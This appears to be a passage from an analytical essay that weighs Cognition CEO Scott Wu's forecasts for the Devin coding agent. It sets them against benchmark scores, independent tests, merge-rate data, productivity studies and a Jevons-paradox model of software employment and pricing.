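People easily confuse the amount of work an agent can do with how long it can run. Wu began his talk by asking how much an agent can do before someone has to step in. On AI & I, Shipper talked about agents running for 10 to 20 minutes, and Wu marvelled in reply at the doubling of "how long these agents can operate". A 50% success rate is also well below what a manager would accept from a colleague, particularly on migrations.

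The 70-day figure comes from SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of the benchmark SWE-bench. Each task gives a model the code of an open-source project and a real problem reported in it, and automatic tests check whether the model's fix works. The human times for this subset are estimates for someone who already knows the code. A newcomer would take longer, which makes the trend harder to compare with METR's broader one.

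Wu then treated the 16- to 64-fold increase as growth in the amount of coding work agents could do, and forecast the same growth again by June 2026. That does not follow from agents handling longer tasks. If most of a team's tickets take an hour, an agent whose limit rises from eight-hour to sixteen-hour tasks completes no more of those tickets. Cognition's *More Devins in More Places* (2026) reports that business customers' use of Devin grew more than tenfold in the first five months of 2026, but use depends on sales as well as ability.

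### The early tests

When Cognition launched Devin in March 2024, it reported that the agent had resolved 13.86% of the SWE-bench problems it attempted, which meant failing about six times in seven. Contrary Research compares this with 4.8% for Anthropic's Claude 2 and 1.7% for GPT-4. In Backlist's *Walden Yan*, Yan puts later scores at 75% and above after two years of reinforcement learning.

Far more people saw the launch video, which had 30 million views on X by the time of the Forbes profile. One demonstration showed Devin taking a paid job from the freelance site Upwork. The following month Carl Brown, an experienced developer with a YouTube channel called Internet of Bugs, reviewed the demonstration step by step. He objected that the client had asked for instructions for setting up some software and Devin had written code instead, and that some of the errors Devin fixed in the video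 were in files it had created. According to TweakTown's *World's 'first AI software engineer' fails 85% of its assigned tasks*, the person who posted the job later released a video supporting Brown.

Brown criticized what Cognition had claimed, and one video could not show how often Devin succeeded. The first independent counts of its successes came after Devin went on general sale in December 2024, at $500 a month. In *Testing Devin*, tuliren (2024) gave it ten tasks on a chat application at Liquid AI, an AI company. Devin fully succeeded at one, the simplest, and partly at another, using $212 in credits.

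Three data scientists at the research lab Answer.AI then gave Devin 20 tasks over a month. *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (2025) reports 3 successes, 14 failures and 3 inconclusive results. The 85% in TweakTown's headline counts the inconclusive results as failures. If the tasks had been a random sample, 3 successes in 20 would be compatible with a true success rate of about 3% to 38%. They were not a random sample, and both tests involved people new to Devin, who may have done less of the setup that Wu considered essential. Even so, the results are far worse than "Most times, it works" suggests.

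Answer.AI's team minded the failures less than the time they spent trying to rescue failing tasks. They also found no pattern in which tasks would work, and similar-looking ones turned out differently. This unpredictability is a more serious objection to Wu's advice than the low score, because "start with the easier ones" only helps if users can tell which tasks Devin can handle. Users can usually tell this about a human junior after a few weeks.

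Experience seems to help somewhat. By April 2025, tuliren was paying for a personal subscription and considered it a good investment, but still complained that AI failed as soon as a task became slightly more complex.

### What became of the 50% forecast

Devin had clearly improved by late 2025. Cognition's *Devin's 2025 Performance Review*, written as an employee appraisal, reports that people merged 67% of Devin's pull requests, up from 34% a year earlier, around the time of the Forbes profile. The company rated Devin as senior at understanding codebases but junior at execution. It was best at clearly specified tasks that would take a junior engineer four to eight hours, and it could not complete an ambiguous project by itself.

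Some of the gains in the appraisal need careful interpretation. At one organisation, people took an average of 30 minutes to fix a security vulnerability and Devin took 1.5 minutes, which Cognition presents as a twentyfold gain in efficiency. If an engineer spends five minutes reviewing each of Devin's fixes, the human time per fix falls by a factor of six.

Wu had forecast that Devin would make more than half of Cognition's pull requests by the end of 2025. The company's later figures mostly count commits, the saved changes that make up a pull request. According to the appraisal, Devin made about a third of the commits on Cognition's web app. On *The Age of Async Agents*, a May 2026 Latent Space podcast with Yan, the host put Devin's share across the company's Devin repositories at 16% in January and 80% in March.

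Devin's 16% share of commits does not quite rule out its having made half the pull requests, because many commits inside its pull requests are credited to the developer, according to Amplifying, which tracks agents' public activity on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. But for the forecast to have been right at that share, people would have to have been credited with more than five commits for each one of Devin's while merging no more pull requests than Devin did. The forecast probably came true after Wu's deadline, by about March.

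Yan said that merged pull requests at Cognition had grown sevenfold in two or three months, while the number of engineers rose by about 10%. By late May, Devin made 89% of the commits from Cognition's engineers, and local agents in Windsurf made the rest. Wu told Lonsdale in 2026 that the company's engineers no longer write code, which goes well beyond his forecast from a year earlier.

Cognition deserves only part of the credit for this. Cole Murray, who built a rival open-source system and appeared alongside Yan, dated the shift to December 2025. He said that with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, an agent could go from a good specification to a finished pull request with very little friction. Wu's forecast depended heavily on when other companies released better models. Customers might also take much longer than Cognition, which has every reason to use its own product and employs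 engineers who know the product's weaknesses.

Wu's promise that a human would stay in control is harder to check. Amplifying found that people merged 60.3% of Devin's public pull requests between late June and mid-August 2026, close to Cognition's figure of 67%. Only 4.9% of the merged pull requests had a review recorded on GitHub first. Developers may read changes without leaving a record, and public repositories include many hobby projects, but these records fall far short of showing that an engineer approved each change. Latent Space warns in its summary of the conversation with Yan and Murray that letting agents merge everything automatically stops working after about two weeks.

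### A team of coworkers

Devin Bots, launched in November 2026, do much more than the junior colleague described on Lenny's Podcast. In Shao's example, someone asks a Bot for an Android version of an iPhone app. The Bot divides up the work, assigns it to Devin agents and keeps the Android app up to date as the iPhone version changes. It joins the team's Slack as a member and contacts people when it is stuck or needs a decision. Shao describes it as a manager for teams of Devins, although Wu had thought "manager" a poor job title for engineers.

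When Cognition announced new funding in December, it wrote that agents could now work as "a team of coworkers" as well as an assistant given individual tasks. A Bot might look after a whole area of a company's software, turning every bug report into a fix. In May 2025 Wu would have classed that as a problem rather than a task and told the user to break it down first.

So far Cognition has reported mainly on demand for Bots, saying that use among its early customers grew tenfold in two weeks. A merge rate would not be enough to judge a Bot that works for weeks, because each pull request could be sound while the project as a whole went in the wrong direction. Wu told Shao that it is "always up to the human where we're driving to". Customers set each Bot's budget and decide which repositories and tools it can use and which changes it can make without approval.

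## What cheap software does to prices and jobs: Cheeky Pint and 20VC

Wu says people will always decide where a project is heading, but that doesn't settle how many people will be needed. On Cheeky Pint in August 2025, John Collison asked him when he would hire his last human engineer. Instead of saying when, Wu predicted that in two to four years engineers will stop using code as their main way of telling a computer what to do, according to excerpts published by Stripe, Collison's company. Collison asked whether they would then look at code as rarely as they now look at assembly, the low-level instructions that software generates from a programmer's code. "Exactly," Wu said. He expected engineers to make architectural decisions and mostly leave the code unread, and he thought there would be "way more software engineers, not fewer".

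The forecast is for some time between August 2027 and August 2029. A month after the forecast, Wu estimated on AI & I that programmers would need both IDEs and agents for about three years, a period that would end in the middle of that range. Cognition's own engineers had stopped writing code by 2026, but they could still have been reading every line of it.

Collison's comparison with assembly makes the change sound easier than it is. Programmers can ignore assembly because the compiler, which translates their code into it, almost never changes the meaning of what they wrote. An instruction in English leaves much of the meaning open. If a shop asks for 10% off for returning customers, the code must specify whether the discount covers delivery and whether it applies on top of a sale. An owner who never reads the code will find out only by testing those cases or hearing from a customer. Wu's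 forecast therefore depends on how well agents test their work and ask about gaps in their instructions, as well as on how well they write code.

### More software, but more engineers?

Wu expects there to be more engineers because of the Jevons paradox. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines had raised Britain's coal consumption, because people found so many new uses for the cheaper power. Wu told Collison that this was truest in software, where "we never seem to run out of demand".

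History supports him. Osmani (2025) points out in *The Efficiency Paradox* that programmers wrote far more software after high-level languages replaced assembly, and again after cloud platforms spared them from running their own servers. In both cases, though, a person still had to write the new programs.

On 20VC in July 2025, Wu was more specific about where the extra demand would come from. He argued that most software often fails its users, while YouTube and TikTok work well because their owners have put so much engineering effort into them. Cheaper engineering could bring a bank's app up to the same standard. Many people would like that, but a bank will pay for it only if a poor app loses it customers or money.

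Whether more software means more engineers depends on how strongly demand responds to price, which economists measure by the price elasticity of demand, *e*. As an illustration, suppose that each engineer's output rises *g*-fold and the price of software falls in proportion. If the elasticity is constant, customers buy *g*^*e* times as much software. Each engineer produces *g* times as much, so the number of engineers needed changes by *g*^*e* ÷ *g*, or *g*^(*e*−1). For a tenfold gain in output, this gives:

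| Elasticity (*e*) | Software bought | Engineers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as much | About a third as many |
| 1 | 10 times as much | The same number |
| 1.5 | 32 times as much | 3.2 times as many |

Customers buy much more software in every row, including the one in which two-thirds of the engineers are no longer needed. Strong demand alone therefore doesn't support Wu's claim about jobs. His own round numbers don't support it either. On 20VC he suggested that engineers could become ten times as efficient and that there could be ten times as much software, which would leave the number of engineers unchanged.

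In this model, total spending on software also changes by a factor of *g*^(*e*−1), because customers buy *g*^*e* times as much at 1/*g* of the price. The number of engineers can grow only if total spending grows, and some of the total will go to the companies that supply the agents. If those companies took half of the total in the most favourable row, there would be 1.6 times as many engineers rather than 3.2, assuming pay stayed the same.

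The formula works only if every program takes some engineer's time, so it fails once agents can produce software without an engineer. Suppose demand grows 32-fold, as in the last row, but agents do nine-tenths of the work alone. Engineers then have to produce about 3.2 times as much software as before, at ten times the old speed, so only about a third as many are needed. If agents do all the work, no engineers are needed, however much software people buy.

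Wu expects people to keep choosing what to build and how to structure it. His jobs forecast depends on that work staying scarce and growing with the amount of software. Devin Bots already do part of this work by breaking projects into tasks themselves.

Companies that sell to programmers have a commercial incentive to believe the Jevons argument. GitLab, which sells tools for managing code, has said there will be "more software and builders than ever". Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, hopes this is true but recommends "a big grain of salt", since GitLab's business depends on that growth and its share price had halved in a year. Wu's incentives are slightly different. He needs programmers to welcome Devin, but Cognition can prosper even if the number of programmers doesn't grow.

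### How large are the gains?

Wu told 20VC that engineers with advanced AI tools were 1.5 to 2 times as productive as those without, and that the gain could reach tenfold in three years (by July 2028).

In the best-known experiment from that period, published in July 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI. METR, the group behind the task-length trends, asked 16 developers to list real tasks in projects they knew well, 246 in all, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

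METR's follow-up of February 2026 suggests that AI speeds developers up but doesn't establish by how much. Developers who returned from the first study took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a plausible range from 38% less to 9% more. For new recruits, the estimate was 4% less. METR warned that these figures probably understated the benefit, because some developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI, and others didn't submit the tasks they most wanted to use it for.

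The developers' mistaken impressions in the first trial are a reason to distrust testimonials. Cognition quotes an engineer at the recruiting company Mercor who calls "10 to 15 times" a lower bound on the gain from Devin. PYMNTS's *Citizens Bank Mobilizes AI to Target $450 Million Operational Savings by 2028* (2026) reports that a pilot at the bank's parent company suggested engineering productivity could rise tenfold.

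Citi, one of Cognition's largest customers, reports a much smaller gain. Its *A stronger bank, built to perform* credits AI tools with freeing about 100,000 hours a week among 30,000 developers. That is 3.3 hours each, or around 8% of a 40-hour week, which is far less than a doubling of output. The average may include many people who barely used the tools.

Wu argued that gains are easier to measure when an agent takes over a whole task, such as a migration, whose hours a manager has already estimated. He has a point about METR's first trial, which mostly studied people working with an assistant on one task at a time. An engineer who gives agents five jobs and goes to a meeting may finish more in a day even if each job takes longer.

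But nobody checks the manager's estimate, because nobody does the migration by hand. The calculation can also leave out failed attempts and the hours people spend rescuing them. Answer.AI's testers minded those hours most. A fairer test would take a backlog of tickets that already have estimates, assign them at random to agents or people, and count all the human time spent getting each change merged and repairing it later.

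### Young programmers

Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied employment directly in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), using records from the American payroll company ADP. By July 2025, the number of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022. Employment among older developers held steady or grew.

Interest rates also rose in 2022, and technology companies stopped the rapid hiring of the pandemic years. Comparing workers within the same companies was an attempt to separate these effects from AI's, and young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI still did worse. This doesn't fully rule out other causes, because a company short of money may cut its junior programmers first for reasons unrelated to AI. The data also end before most employers had agents that could finish whole tasks, so they provide little evidence about Devin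 itself.

In Wu's "officer's school", beginners skip the dull work, but employers paid beginners largely because somebody had to do that work. If Devin does it for less, a new graduate may be ready for something more interesting and still find that nobody is hiring for it.

Total employment could still rise, as Wu predicts. In February 2026 the trading firm Citadel Securities, using data from the job site Indeed, reported that postings for software engineers were 11% higher than a year earlier. But postings measure hiring plans rather than jobs filled, and they had fallen a long way before this rise. Banks were less optimistic by the summer. Stan (2026) reports in *Citi CEO* that Citi's chief executive, Jane Fraser, admitted that job dislocations were already under way.

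### Charging for work instead of seats

Software companies have usually charged by the seat, a fixed monthly fee for each employee with an account. That works for a tool that makes each employee somewhat faster but works badly for an agent, because one engineer may run five Devins or fifty, and a customer that needs fewer engineers will buy fewer seats. Wu told Collison that one of the main changes AI companies needed was usage-based pricing, in which customers pay for the work done. a16z's *AI is upending SaaS pricing* (SaaS is software sold by subscription) describes the same move from charging by user to charging by output. a16z, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, later invested in Cognition.

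In April 2025 Cognition added a $20 entry plan for Devin, which had cost at least $500 a month. The change mostly lowered the minimum purchase. The $500 plan included 250 units of computing at $2 each, while the new plan charged $2.25 a unit, so $20 bought about nine units, or a little over two hours of Devin's work. Programmers could now try Devin cheaply, but companies that used it heavily saved nothing per unit. The cost of a finished task could fall only if Devin used fewer units. In December 2026 Cognition said it had made Devin's sessions up to 40% more cost-efficient.

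Wu told 20VC that Cognition aimed to charge about a tenth of the value of the engineering time Devin saved. If an engineer's hour costs $100, a task that saves ten hours would cost about $100 instead of $1,000. That pricing would pass most of the saving to the customer, as the Jevons argument requires, but the customer might keep it as profit instead of ordering more software.

Customers with usage pricing also pay for failed tasks. In the test at Liquid AI, both failed and finished tasks used up credits. When an agent keeps working without making progress, a per-seat customer loses only time, but a usage customer also pays for the extra work.

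### Agents as customers

Wu also expected agents to become buyers. Cognition's staff ordered food and office supplies by asking Devin in Slack, and once had it seek a refund for a cancelled flight. According to Stripe, Devin argued with the airline's chat agent, demanded to speak to a human and got the refund.

Many websites forbid or try to block automated visitors. An agent can get around this by logging in as its owner, but then the website can't tell the agent from the owner, and the agent can do anything the owner can. Wu wanted more "delegating of access", so that a website would know an agent was acting for someone with their permission. A useful version might let Devin spend up to $200 at one office-supplies shop until Friday, and let its owner cancel the permission at any time. Stripe, as a payments company, would have an obvious interest in providing this.

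Many airline passengers give up on small refunds because arguing takes an hour, which benefits airlines. If an agent will argue for a few dollars, far more people will claim, which is the Jevons paradox applied to complaints. Airlines could respond by paying sooner, or by making it harder for both agents and people to reach anyone who can approve a refund.

### The Windsurf weekend

Cognition bought Windsurf over a weekend in July 2025. OpenAI's attempt to buy the company had collapsed, and on Friday the 11th Google announced it was hiring Windsurf's founders and licensing its technology. Wu told Collison he heard the news when everyone else did and contacted Windsurf cold that evening. The two sides shook hands on Saturday, worked on the legal documents through Sunday night, and signed at nine on Monday morning. The 20VC show notes list the price as $220 million.

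Windsurf's core researchers and product engineers had gone to Google, so critics wondered what was left to buy. Wu answered that Windsurf still had its customers, its intellectual property and a strong sales, marketing and operations staff, which Cognition had been slow to build of its own.

Three weeks later, his company laid off 30 people and offered the roughly 200 who remained nine months' pay to leave (Riley, 2026, *AI coding startup Cognition raises $2B at $48B valuation*). Those who stayed faced six-day weeks of 80 hours or more. This makes Wu's praise for the team harder to take at face value, though these terms were consistent with how Cognition already worked.

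Windsurf also showed how vulnerable a coding company can be to its suppliers. In June 2025, while OpenAI was trying to buy Windsurf, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to the Claude models that many of its users preferred. Cognition also relies on such models, and Anthropic's Claude Code competes with Devin.

Collison asked which layers of the AI industry would become more competitive. Wu answered that "all the layers are going to do very well", and said people always made fun of him for this answer. He argued that profits go to any layer whose companies do something others can't easily copy. Nvidia designs chips and TSMC manufactures them, and both prosper because each needs the other.

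The comparison leaves out that Anthropic and OpenAI both sell coding agents in competition with Cognition's, whereas TSMC does not sell its own chips in competition with Nvidia's. Wu had a better argument on 20VC, where he expected three to five major model makers to survive. If one raised its prices or withdrew its models, Cognition could turn to another. The company now advertises that it can "choose and combine the models best suited to the work", including its own, as Riley reports. Wu told Every that a start-up's edge has to be "speed and focus", and that Cognition's focus was the messy detail of real software engineering, but a model maker with far more money could decide to focus on that too.

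### Revenue, and whose work Citi saved

Cognition has so far grown quickly despite these competitors. The 20VC show notes list its annual recurring revenue as $80 million in July 2025. Lonsdale reports that customers used Devin more in the first few months of 2026 than in all of 2025. Later figures are for run-rate revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year.

| Date | Run-rate revenue | Valuation | Valuation ÷ revenue | Source |
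|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | $492 million | $26 billion | 53 | Riley |
| September 2026 | Nearly $900 million | $48 billion | About 53 | Riley |
| December 2026 | Over $1.4 billion | $78 billion | About 56 | Cognition |

Cognition's valuation tripled in just over six months mainly because its revenue did; investors have valued each dollar of that revenue at about the same high rate throughout. This supports Wu's view that a company can do well without building its own base models, but it doesn't show how much of the revenue Cognition passes on to model makers. Customers who pay by usage can also cut their spending much faster than those with annual seats.

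Between September and December, Devin's merged pull requests per day rose by 95%, while Cognition's run-rate revenue rose by about 56%, so the company was earning roughly a fifth less per merged pull request. The comparison is rough, because the revenue includes other products and pull requests vary in size, but it fits the first half of the Jevons argument, that customers spend more in total on work as it gets cheaper. It doesn't test the second half, which is about engineers, because this spending went to agents.

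Citi is the most informative case. EconoTimes' *Cognition CEO Projects Citi Could Save About $1.5 Billion in 2026* reports that the bank's engineers began using Devin in July 2025 and that about 14,000 had it by October 2026. Fraser told investors that spending on technology vendors had fallen 30% in a year and that the project was helping Citi keep more work in-house. EconoTimes also reports that Citi was finishing launches of products built with Devin 30% to 40% faster than earlier launches.

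Cognition credits Devin with the whole 30% cut, but a bank can also reduce its vendor bill by renegotiating contracts or finishing old projects. The company claims a return of more than 20 times what Citi paid for Devin. Wu gave a range of six to 15 times for customers, with an average of about 12, and nobody has audited either figure. He also projected that Citi could save $1.5 billion in 2026. A 30% cut would save that much only if Citi had been paying its vendors $5 billion a year, and EconoTimes doesn't report the total.

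To the extent that Devin produced the saving, much of it came from work that programmers at other companies used to do. Citi's vendors lose the contracts, and their staff lose the work unless other customers order more. Citi's headcount doesn't include those people, so the bank could hire engineers, as Wu predicts, while the total number employed by Citi and its suppliers fell.
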